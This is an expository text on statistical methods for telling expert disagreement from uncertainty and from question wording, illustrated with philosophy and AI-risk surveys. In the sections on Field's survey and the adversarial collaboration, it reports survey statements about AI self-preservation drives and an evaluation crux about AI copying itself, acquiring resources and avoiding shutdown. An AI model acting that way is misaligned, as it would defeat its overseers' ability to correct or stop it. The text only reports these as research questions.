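Two fields can have the same polarization index even if one is split by profession and the other has members of every profession on both sides. To see who disagrees with whom, an analyst has to sort the experts into groups. Some groups are known beforehand, such as academics or the employees of AI companies. Others, called latent camps, are groups of like-minded respondents that the analyst infers from their answers. Latent camps need much stronger evidence than known groups, because they may be an artifact of the method used to find them.

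### Groups known beforehand

For known groups, the variance splits exactly into two parts. If group g contains a share w of the experts and has mean m_g and variance v_g, and the overall mean is m, then

total variance = Σ w(m_g − m)² + Σ w v_g.

The first sum is the variance between groups and the second is the variance within them. Suppose Panel B has five academics and five company employees. Four academics and one employee answer 30 percent, while one academic and four employees answer 70. The academics average 38 and the employees 62, so the variance between groups is 12² = 144. The variance within each group is 256, so the total variance is 400. Profession accounts for 144/400, or 36 percent, of the variance.

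Even two random groups of five would account for 11 percent on average. A permutation test shuffles the labels and counts how often a random grouping accounts for at least as much as the real one. Of the 252 ways to divide these ten people into two groups of five, 52 produce a split at least this uneven, which gives a p-value of 0.21. Ten people are too few to show that profession matters here.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos apply the same idea to distance from unimodality. In one of their simulated examples, the ratings of a misogynistic comment score 0.62 overall, but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so gender explains much of the division. They compare real groups with random groups of the same sizes and warn against pooling items before making the comparison. If women rate one comment as more toxic and men rate another as more toxic, each group's pooled ratings have two peaks and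 the effect of gender disappears. An analyst should therefore split the variance separately for each question.

They also searched each comment's raters for any group of three or more with no polarization. In two datasets with at least 70 ratings per comment, they found one for every comment. This is unsurprising, because with so many raters and so few options, at least three people will always give the same answer, and anyone who chooses the group after seeing the answers can pick those people.

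### K-means

The simplest way to infer camps is k-means.

1. Choose the number of groups, k, and a starting centre for each.
2. Assign every expert to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the experts assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group.

Each round reduces the variance within groups or leaves it the same. The final grouping can depend on the starting centres, so analysts run the procedure many times and keep the result with the least variance within groups. With several questions, each expert's answers form a point with one coordinate per question.

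K-means with k = 2 splits Panel B into its two camps and Panel C into its majority and its dissenters. It also splits Panel A, even though that panel has one large central group. It separates either the experts at 10 and 30 percent or those at 70 and 90 percent from everyone else. Each split accounts for 56 percent of the variance, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

The groups also depend on the scale. The eight experts from earlier answered 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003, 1, 2, 2 and 3 percent. On a scale of percentage points, k-means groups the expert at 1 percent with the four near zero, although 1 percent is hundreds of times larger than their answers. On a logarithmic scale, it groups that expert with those at 2 and 3 percent.

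### Mixture models

K-means puts each expert entirely in one group. A mixture model allows for overlap by treating the answers as draws from several distributions, usually normal ones. With two groups, the density is

f(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + π₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂),

where N is the normal density and π₁ and π₂ are the groups' shares of the field. Analysts usually fit the model by expectation-maximization.

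1. Start with a guess for each group's share, mean and standard deviation.
2. In the expectation step, calculate the probability that each expert belongs to each group, given the current guesses.
3. In the maximization step, recalculate the shares, means and standard deviations, weighting each expert by those probabilities.
4. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

Suppose the current guess is two groups of equal size, with means of 30 and 70 percent and standard deviations of 10 points. An expert who answers 45 is 15 points from one mean and 25 from the other. The density of the lower group at 45 is e² = 7.4 times that of the upper group, so the expert belongs to the lower group with probability 7.4/8.4, or 88 percent. The analyst then recalculates both means, counting this expert as 0.88 of a member of the lower group and 0.12 of a member of the upper group.

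Heaping, where many people give the same round number, can produce a false group. If 20 people answer exactly 50 percent, the model can centre one group on that value and improve the fit without limit by shrinking the group's standard deviation towards zero. The group then reflects a preference for round numbers rather than a shared view. Software usually limits the shrinkage by setting a minimum standard deviation, but a narrow group centred on a popular answer may still result from rounding.

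### Latent classes for categorical answers

Latent class analysis is the equivalent method for yes-or-no and other categorical answers. Each class has its own probability for each answer, and the model assumes that answers to different questions are independent within a class. Under this assumption, any correlation between answers in the whole sample comes from differences between the classes.

Suppose a field is split into two equal groups. Each expert in the first group answers yes to any question with a probability of 90 percent, and each expert in the second with a probability of 10 percent. The chance that a random expert belongs to the first group and answers yes, yes, no is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0405. For the second group it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0045. An expert with those answers therefore belongs to the first group with a probability of 90 percent.

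Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible answer patterns, so the data contain seven independent proportions. A two-class model also has seven parameters, so it will usually fit perfectly whether or not the classes exist. With four questions, there are 15 independent proportions and nine parameters, so the model can fail to fit. The model also assumes that answers to different questions are independent within each class. If two questions have nearly the same wording, people will answer them alike because of the wording, and the analysis may produce an extra class to account for it.

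### Choosing the number of groups

Adding groups always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for stopping. The usual one for mixture and latent class models is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2 ln L + q ln n,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, q the number of parameters and n the number of respondents. The model with the lowest BIC wins. Going from one normal distribution to two adds three parameters, so with 100 respondents −2 ln L has to fall by more than 3 × ln 100 = 13.8.

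Analysts using k-means often choose the number of groups by comparing silhouettes. For each expert, let a be the average distance to the other members of the same group, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The expert's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the analyst picks the number of groups with the highest average. Panel B's average is 1, the maximum. A common rule of thumb treats averages above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of structure, but the arbitrary split of Panel A averages 0.62, and a large sample spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and cut at 50 averages 0.63. The silhouette is undefined for a single group, so this method can never select one group, even when the field is undivided.

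An analyst can also draw many random subsamples, cluster each one, and choose the number of groups that most consistently puts the same pairs of people together. Liu (2011) notes in *Using Latent Profile Models and Unstructured Growth Mixture Models* that choosing the number of classes is difficult, and harder still when the model has the wrong form. The form is nearly always wrong for expert probabilities, because they don't follow normal distributions.

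### Groups found in a single population

The most serious problem with these methods is that they return groups even when everyone comes from one population. Splitting evenly spread opinions down the middle produces two groups that account for 75 percent of the variance. BIC is supposed to guard against unnecessary groups, but it can also favor more than one group when a single population has a skewed distribution.

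Suppose experts' probabilities of some catastrophe follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 percent, so the density is highest at zero and falls smoothly. An analyst could replace the best single normal curve with two, one containing 78 percent of the experts with a mean of 5.7 percent and the other containing 22 percent with a mean of 25 percent. With suitable standard deviations, this lowers −2 ln L by at least 0.32 per respondent on average, or 32 for 100 respondents, which is more than twice the penalty. The analyst would then report a large sceptical camp and a smaller worried one, even though the second curve only fits the tail of a single distribution.

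Growth mixture models sort people by how their scores change over time. Bauer and Curran showed in 2003 that several classes can appear optimal in these models even when the data come from a single population, if the data are not normal. *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) argues that in many applications there are probably no real classes, and that the fitted ones approximate a continuum.

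Using latent classes to approximate an oddly shaped distribution is legitimate if the analyst says so. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* distinguishes this use from looking for normally distributed subgroups. Researchers often use the same fit statistics for both, and then give meaning to classes that are only there to fit the shape. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) describe the approximation as a set of bars standing in for a smooth curve, where each bar's position is a class mean and its height is the size of the class. They note that researchers often want to read such classes as literal subpopulations. Sterba and Bauer (2014) contrast these models with ones in which people differ continuously, which are the natural alternatives to any claim that experts fall into camps.

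### Checks on a grouping

A first precaution is to check whether a single population could explain the data as well as separate groups do. In the example above, an exponential distribution, which has only one parameter, would normally have a better BIC than the two normal curves, but only if the analyst includes it in the comparison. The analyst can also simulate rounded samples from the best-fitting single skewed distribution, as for the dip test, and see how often the clustering method finds equally convincing groups. It also helps to repeat the analysis in log odds, because a group that appears only because the data have a long tail may disappear when the scale changes.

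The most popular check is stability. The analyst resamples the respondents, clusters them again and measures how often pairs of people stay together. Panel A fails this check because its split flips from one side to the other. But a large sample from an exponential distribution, which has no separate groups, passes because the method cuts off roughly the same tail every time. Replication in a new survey has the same weakness. Failing either check is good evidence against the camps, but passing both shows only that the shape of the distribution is stable.

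A better check is to use the groups to predict answers that the analyst left out of the clustering. Muthén's *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling* replied to Bauer and Curran by proposing new statistical tests and checks on the meaning of the classes. Its example relates classes of mathematics achievement in grades 7 to 10 to dropping out of high school. A class that predicts something it was not built from probably captures something real. But the pupils could still lie on a continuum, because those with low scores may drop out more often whether or not they form a distinct group.

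Researchers should therefore compare how well the group label and the original score predict experts' answers to other questions. Suppose the low camp contains experts who gave answers from 0 to 15 percent. If the camps are real, an expert at 14 percent should answer other questions much like an expert at 2 percent and quite unlike one at 17 percent. If opinion is a continuum, the expert at 14 percent should resemble the one at 17 percent. Few studies make this comparison, probably because it requires many respondents near the boundary.

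### Structure across questions

Camps are more interesting when the same people side together on many questions. The simplest evidence of this is the correlation between answers to two questions, which is 1 when everyone's position on one determines their position on the other and 0 when there is no linear relation. In the earlier example of Panel B, the correlation is 1 if the five people who are low on the first question are also low on the second, and 0.2 if only three of them are.

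Principal component analysis summarizes a table of correlations. It finds the weighted combination of answers that varies most between people, then the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component's eigenvalue divided by the number of questions is the share of the total variance that the component explains. If nine questions all have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, and the first component explains 38 percent of the variance.

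A large first component shows that experts differ along a common dimension, but not whether they cluster at its two ends or are spread evenly along it, because both patterns can produce the same correlations. To show that there are two camps, an analyst has to plot the experts' scores on the component and look for a gap, or apply the tests for peaks.

Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s, correlates people instead of questions. Each participant sorts a set of statements into a fixed grid, with a few places at "most agree" and "most disagree" and more in the middle. The analyst correlates every pair of sorts and extracts factors, each of which represents a shared viewpoint. A participant's loading on a factor shows how closely their sort matches it. Because everyone fills in the same grid, the method ignores differences in overall level. Two experts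 who put a set of risks in the same order will match perfectly, even if one thinks every risk is tiny and the other thinks every risk is huge. Researchers usually choose a small and deliberately varied group of participants, so the results show which viewpoints exist but not how many people hold them.

Cultural consensus theory, from Romney, Weller and Batchelder in 1986, asks whether one shared set of answers could lie behind everyone's responses. In the simplest version, with true-or-false questions, person i knows the shared answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise tosses a coin. Two people match if both know the answer, and half of the time if either has to guess. Their matching rate is therefore

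m = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2, so DᵢDⱼ = 2m − 1.

If the theory holds, a single factor (the list of D values) explains the whole table of corrected matches. By convention, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and no one should have a negative D.

The three-to-one rule is lenient. Suppose a panel has two equal camps, and members match on 82 percent of questions within a camp and 66 percent across camps. The corrected matches are 0.64 and 0.32, and the ratio of the eigenvalues is (0.64 + 0.32) / (0.64 − 0.32) = 3, so the panel just passes. With eight people in one camp and two in the other, the ratio is 4 even if the camps agree with each other no more often than chance. The two dissenters would then have D values of zero, so the analyst should check everyone's D as well as the ratio. D, which the theory calls "competence", measures agreement with the prevailing answers,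 so experts who share the same wrong answers will have high D values.

### The PhilPapers survey

The data on philosophers are unusually rich because philosophers have answered so many questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 of 7,685 invited philosophers completed. Everyone saw 40 main questions and at least 10 of another 60. On several questions the field looks almost evenly split. About 38 percent accept or lean towards Platonism about abstract objects and 42 percent towards nominalism, while 44 percent think aesthetic value is objective and 41 percent think it is subjective.

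To see whether answers to different questions were correlated, Bourget and Chalmers coded each answer from −2 (reject) to 2 (accept) and ran a principal component analysis on 101 variables. The first component explained 12.3 percent of the variance and the second 8.8 percent. If the answers were unrelated, each component would explain about 1 percent. The first component combines rationalism with realism, especially about morality, and the second may reflect a science-friendly outlook. Six components together explained about 36 percent of the variance.

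If two equal camps split 80–20 in opposite directions on every question, the first component would explain about 37 percent of the variance. It actually explains 12.3 percent, which is roughly what would result if the two camps split 67–33, or if experts differed by a mild continuous tendency instead of forming camps.

Bourget and Chalmers also clustered the answers, treating two views as close if they had a strong positive or negative correlation. Theism, for example, is close to views on abortion, naturalism and physicalism. They found some small clusters, but the correlations "do not amount to large clusters of closely related views". Philosophers therefore seem more like the population DiMaggio and colleagues imagined, in which people who agree on one issue disagree on the next, than like a field with two schools of thought. This evidence is indirect because they grouped views rather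 than philosophers.

Bourget and Chalmers warn that the results depend on which questions the survey asks. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013), their analysis of the 2009 survey, covered 30 central questions and found a few components that predicted much of the variation. Adding many specialized questions probably diluted this pattern. About half the respondents also did not answer all 100 questions, so the researchers had to estimate the missing answers statistically. Estimating them from the pattern in the other answers can make that pattern look stronger than it is.

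### Field's survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) makes the clearest claim that AI experts fall into two camps, based on a survey of 111 of them. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 percent replied. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

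Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from 42 interviews with AI researchers, using Anthropic's language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety. The survey also asked respondents how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and when they thought humanity should build AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

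Field then calculated the correlations between the statements and drew a network linking each pair whose correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. He describes two worldviews in the result.

| Viewpoint | Statements |
|---|---|
| AI as a controllable tool | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals; catastrophic risks are generally overstated; we can always turn off AIs that behave badly |
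| AI as an uncontrollable agent | Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs; technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

The paper says that experts "cluster into two viewpoints", but its network groups statements rather than experts. The same pattern would appear if experts varied along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with positive correlations among statements at each end and negative ones between the ends. The correlations are also modest. Agreement that advanced AI is too far away to worry about correlates at 0.33 with agreement that the risks are overstated, so one answer accounts for about 11 percent of the variance in the other.

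The published percentages also show that the viewpoints overlap. About 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20 percent must therefore have agreed with both statements, which belong to opposite worldviews. These people may think the risks are exaggerated but still deserve attention, which is a coherent middle position.

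Known groups, such as professions, explain little of the disagreement. Safety researchers gave the statement that the risks are overstated an average rating of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry professionals. Based on these averages and the overall standard deviation of 1.19, profession accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance, its largest share for any of the nine statements. The rest is disagreement within professions. Probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements, because their averages are all multiples of one seventh.

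Field also links the viewpoints to familiarity with AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Only 21 percent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had only heard of it or had never heard of it. (The abstract mistakenly gives the 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.) Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than humans, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

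Across three safety terms and the five statements in the table, the strongest correlation was −0.30, between knowing instrumental convergence and believing in the off switch. Knowing the terms was almost unrelated to agreeing that researchers should be concerned, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.09. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Worried people could equally be reading more about safety, or the few safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, could be producing much of the correlation. Repeating the calculation without those researchers would easily test the last explanation.

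The survey included an experiment that might have distinguished between these explanations. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article. Opinions hardly changed, which Field takes as support for robust and distinct worldviews. But a few minutes of reading would probably also fail to change the opinions of people who lie along a continuum.

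The data support a dimension of concern about AI, but they don't settle whether there are two camps. Plotting each respondent's total score on the five statements would be more informative than the network. With just over 80 people rating the statements, two camps would stand out only if there were a fairly deep dip in the number of people with scores between them.

### The adversarial collaboration

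The Forecasting Research Institute instead chose the camps in advance. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's follow-up to the extinction tournament, which brought together 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts referred by the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

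The sceptics and the concerned group spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median probability | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
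|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 5.8 |
| End | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 5.3 |

The gap narrowed by a fifth in percentage points but only by about 8 percent in log odds. Even this narrowing overstates the debate's effect, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Limited movement is common in such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participating scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift and 41 percent said it was complicated.

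Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that misunderstanding explained the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. In one of their examples, a sceptic whose forecast is 1 percent might give a crux a 20 percent chance of happening, and move to 3.37 percent if it happens and 0.41 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new forecasts average 1 percent, as they must for someone with consistent beliefs.

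The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 points, or by about 5 percent. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something other than the short-term developments examined. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that a single decisive question was always unlikely, since people who expected one would already disagree less.

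Longer-term expectations explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass humans at most economically important cognitive tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. But the sceptics' median date for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of a broader set of severe outcomes within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing. The groups also had different general assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

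None of this shows how common either view is. The organisers chose to make the groups equal in size and to leave out experts with views in between. Suppose the opinions of 200 experts follow a single bell curve with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points. If the organisers invited the 11 lowest and the 11 highest, the two groups would average about 20 and 80 percent, with nobody between roughly 26 and 74. Every method described above would find two camps in that sample, even though opinions in the whole field form a single cluster.

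The same selection limits what the project can explain. The sceptics and the concerned participants also differed in occupation and social circle, so a difference between superforecasters and AI specialists could be mistaken for one between sceptical and concerned people. People with middling estimates may disagree with both groups for reasons that never came up. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that members of the same group also disagreed about which dangers were most likely, and it suggests looking for schools of thought within each group. Finding these schools and estimating how many experts belong to each would require a much larger sample, recruited without regard to people's answers.

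## Separating disagreement from uncertainty and from the wording of the question

An average of several experts' forecasts can be wide because every expert is unsure, or because experts who are each quite sure contradict one another. Some of the spread may not reflect anyone's beliefs, since people often answer differently when a question is reworded or repeated. A better questionnaire can reduce the spread that comes from wording, but not the spread that comes from disagreement or a lack of evidence.

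### Splitting the variance of a pooled distribution

A pooled distribution is the average of the experts' own distributions. Drawing a value from it amounts to picking an expert at random and then drawing from that expert's distribution. The distance from the value to the overall mean, m, is the distance to that expert's mean, mᵢ, plus the distance from mᵢ to m. Squaring this sum produces two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because each expert's values are centred on mᵢ. This gives the law of total variance, which is the same split as for known groups, with each expert's distribution taking the place of a group:

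total variance = average of vᵢ + average of (mᵢ − m)²,

where vᵢ is the variance of expert i's own distribution. The average of the vᵢ measures uncertainty, and the variance of the means measures disagreement.

For a yes-or-no event, an expert who gives a probability p has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p).

| Answers of two experts | Pooled probability | Total variance | Within experts | Between experts | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
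|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 percent | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 and 99 percent | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.2401 | 0.92 bits |
| 1 and 10 percent | 5.5% | 0.0520 | 0.0500 | 0.0020 | 0.03 bits |

A pooled forecast alone doesn't show whether experts are uncertain or disagree. It can be 50 percent because two experts both said 50 percent, or because one said 1 percent and the other said 99 percent. In the first case both experts are as unsure as possible, while in the second each is almost certain that the other is wrong.

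The Jensen–Shannon divergence makes the same split using entropy, which measures how evenly probability is divided. It equals the entropy of the pooled distribution minus the average entropy of the experts' own distributions. If half the experts say 1 percent and half say 99 percent, the pooled probability is 50 percent, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each expert's own distribution has an entropy of 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of disagreement. The divergence is the average amount someone would learn about a value drawn from the pool by finding out which expert it came from. It also works for categories with no order, and it stays finite when an expert gives an outcome zero probability.

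Both measures give low values for disagreement about rare events. If one expert gives an event a 1 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent, their estimates differ tenfold, yet disagreement makes up only 4 percent of the total variance. Most of the variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty, since even someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance is still quite unsure whether it will happen. The difference in log odds is more informative for such answers.

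Neither measure shows the shape of the disagreement. In each of Panels A, B and C, the variance between experts is 0.04 out of a total of 0.25, so disagreement accounts for 16 percent of the variance. The divergences are 0.130, 0.119 and 0.129 bits respectively, so Panel B, which has two equal camps, looks slightly less divided than the others.

The split is more useful for quantities such as dates. Suppose one expert expects an invention around 2040 and another around 2080, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The pooled variance is 10² + 20² = 500, and four-fifths of it comes from disagreement. Two experts who both expect the invention around 2060, each with a standard deviation of 22.4 years, have the same pooled mean and variance but no disagreement.

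### Disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty

Most economic surveys collect only point forecasts, so economists have often used the spread of those forecasts to measure uncertainty. They can check this measure with surveys that also ask each forecaster to assign probabilities to several ranges of inflation or growth.

In 1987, Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros compared disagreement with uncertainty in a quarterly survey of American forecasters. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the point forecasts and uncertainty by the average standard deviation of the forecasters' own probability distributions. Disagreement usually understated uncertainty, although the two moved together to some extent.

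In 2010 Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng offered an explanation based on forecast errors. Part of each error comes from shocks that hit everyone's forecast, such as an unexpected oil crisis, and part is peculiar to the forecaster. Common shocks don't make forecasters disagree, because nobody saw them coming. In this model,

uncertainty = disagreement + variance of future common shocks.

Disagreement is therefore a reasonable stand-in for uncertainty over short horizons and in calm periods, when common shocks are small. It becomes less reliable as the horizon lengthens, because more shocks can occur before the outcome is known. Lahiri and Sheng found support for this in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the successor to the survey Zarnowitz and Lambros used. Later studies offer less support for using disagreement this way, even for ordinary economic forecasts. In 2016, Joshua Abel, Robert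 Rich and colleagues found only a very weak relation between disagreement and uncertainty in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters.

Disagreement does put a lower limit on how uncertain experts ought to be. If the outcome turns out to be y, then

average of (mᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + variance between the experts' means.

Whatever the outcome, the experts' average squared error can't be smaller than the variance between their estimates. If the experts' own variances average less than this, they are overconfident as a group, and we can know this before the outcome. In the example of 2040 and 2080, an outcome in 2060 would put both experts wrong by two of their own standard deviations, while an outcome in 2040 would make one right and the other wrong by four.

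Showing each expert's distribution separately avoids choosing a summary. Granger Morgan and David Keith did this in 1995 after interviewing 16 American climate scientists. They drew one bar per expert for quantities such as the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Most of the bars for warming overlapped heavily, but one scientist gave a narrow range close to zero.

A pooled curve would have nearly hidden that scientist's view. Suppose 15 experts each expect 3 degrees of warming with a standard deviation of 1.5, and one expects 0.3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.2. The pooled standard deviation is 1.59 degrees, barely more than the 1.5 it would be if the dissenter agreed with everyone else. Disagreement makes up 17 percent of the pooled variance, but mild differences among all 16 experts could produce the same percentage.

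### Averaging the AI timelines

The best-known forecasts of when machines will outperform people come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, whose 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers combined the 1,714 sets of answers in three steps.

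1. Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability, such as a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50.
2. The researchers fitted a smooth cumulative curve to each respondent's three points, using a gamma distribution.
3. For each year, they averaged the probabilities on all the curves.

The averaged curve reaches 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047. Grace and colleagues drew a band around it to show how precisely the survey estimated the average. The band was narrower than in 2022, but they warn that this reflects the larger sample and doesn't mean opinions converged.

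Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers and showed how widely they vary around the average. A band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. After combining the question about tasks with a similar one about occupations, Adamczewski found that the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1 and 60 percent. Respondents did not seem to expect such a wide range of views. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing, only 10 percent chose "a lot".

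In the occupations question, disagreement is easily mistaken for uncertainty. According to Adamczewski's recalculation, the averaged curve reaches 20 percent in 2051 and 80 percent only in 2843. The raw answers show that most AI researchers are far more definite about the date than this spread of centuries suggests. The table covers the half of the sample that had to give dates for fixed probabilities.

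| Median number of years until the chance is | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 | 40 |
| 50 percent | 20 | 70 |
| 90 percent | 50 | 100 |
| Middle 70 percent of answers for the 50 percent date | 7 to 50 | 20 to 200 |

For occupations, the chance rises from 10 percent in 40 years to 90 percent in 100 years, a 2.5-fold increase in the number of years. The number of years until respondents put the chance at 50 percent varies by a factor of 10 between respondents, even without the most extreme 30 percent of them.

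Treating both ranges as parts of normal distributions on a logarithmic scale gives a rough split of the variance. The middle 80 percent of a normal distribution spans 2.56 standard deviations, and the middle 70 percent spans 2.07. For occupations, the typical respondent's own standard deviation is about 0.16 powers of ten and the standard deviation between respondents is about 0.48, so disagreement accounts for about 90 percent of the total variance. For tasks, the figures are 0.39 and 0.41, so disagreement accounts for just over half. These shares are approximate because the medians for the three probabilities may not describe any one person. Still, the respondents to the occupations question must be badly overconfident as a group unless much of the spread comes from careless or confused answers.

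The same numbers explain a split that Adamczewski found in the reanalysis. He plotted the probabilities that respondents' curves give for single years. For automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, he found one large cluster near 0 percent and another near 100, and he describes opinion as extremely polarized. He found no division this strong for tasks in any year.

Two clusters of this kind can appear even when the experts don't fall into two camps. Suppose the experts' central dates follow a single bell curve with standard deviation τ, and each expert's own distribution is a bell curve with standard deviation s. The probabilities that experts give for the year at the centre of the dates form a single peak at 50 percent if τ is less than s, spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent if τ equals s, and pile up at both ends if τ is greater than s. The same rule holds for dates on a logarithmic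 scale. With τ three times s, as in the estimate for occupations, about a third of the experts give less than 10 percent and another third give more than 90. With τ close to s, as for tasks, the probabilities hardly pile up at all. The clusters therefore show that respondents differ by more than their own stated uncertainty, but an analyst looking for camps should plot the central dates.

The variance of the dates in plain years would be useless here because some people answered "never" or "infinity", which the researchers replaced with 100 million years. The mean answer for the 50 percent date of the occupations question is 784,000 years, while the median is 70. About 390 people probably received this version, so three answers of "never" would be enough to produce a mean of that size. Averaging probabilities instead of dates avoids the problem, because an answer of "never" counts as a probability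 of zero in each year's average.

Fitting curves can also distort the split between uncertainty and disagreement. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. In one case that Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98 percent. More flexible curves barely changed the average, but the individual curves could still have the wrong width. A curve that reaches near-certainty too early makes the respondent look too confident, and so overstates disagreement relative to uncertainty.

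### Tasks, occupations and the form of the question

Grace and colleagues asked 774 respondents about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the answers imply that machines will be able to do every task before they can do every occupation.

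| Year in which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 survey | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian news site, which reports that the researchers still don't know why the gap is so large. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is not a fluke of one sample. By comparison, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to master every task only 11 years earlier than everyone else.

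Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led people to give later dates. People may also associate occupations with physical work more than they do tasks.

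Respondents may also have been imagining when employers would actually replace workers, even though both questions told them to think about feasibility and not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, mistakenly describes full automation as requiring economic deployment. If the report could make this mistake, some respondents probably did too.

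Differences in definition can't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. The form of the question also affects the dates, even when the definition stays fixed. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave a date for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three dates. For machines that can do every task, the 50 percent point was 17 years away for those who gave dates and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. In the raw answers, people who gave dates had a median of 20 years for a 50 percent chance, while people who gave probabilities had a median of 30 percent for 20 years.

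Grace and colleagues assigned the two forms at random, so the groups should have held the same opinions on average. With hundreds of people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain a twofold difference. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, and the published curve weights them equally. A chart of all the answers therefore includes some spread that would disappear if everyone had received the same form. Adamczewski acknowledges this and notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject unstable instead of divided.

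### A millionfold change in the public's answers

The largest wording effect comes from a survey of the public by the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when they asked for a percentage, and about one in 30 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. The answers differ by a factor of 1.5 million. Grace and colleagues describe the experiment as one on risks from AI and put the difference at nearly six orders of magnitude.

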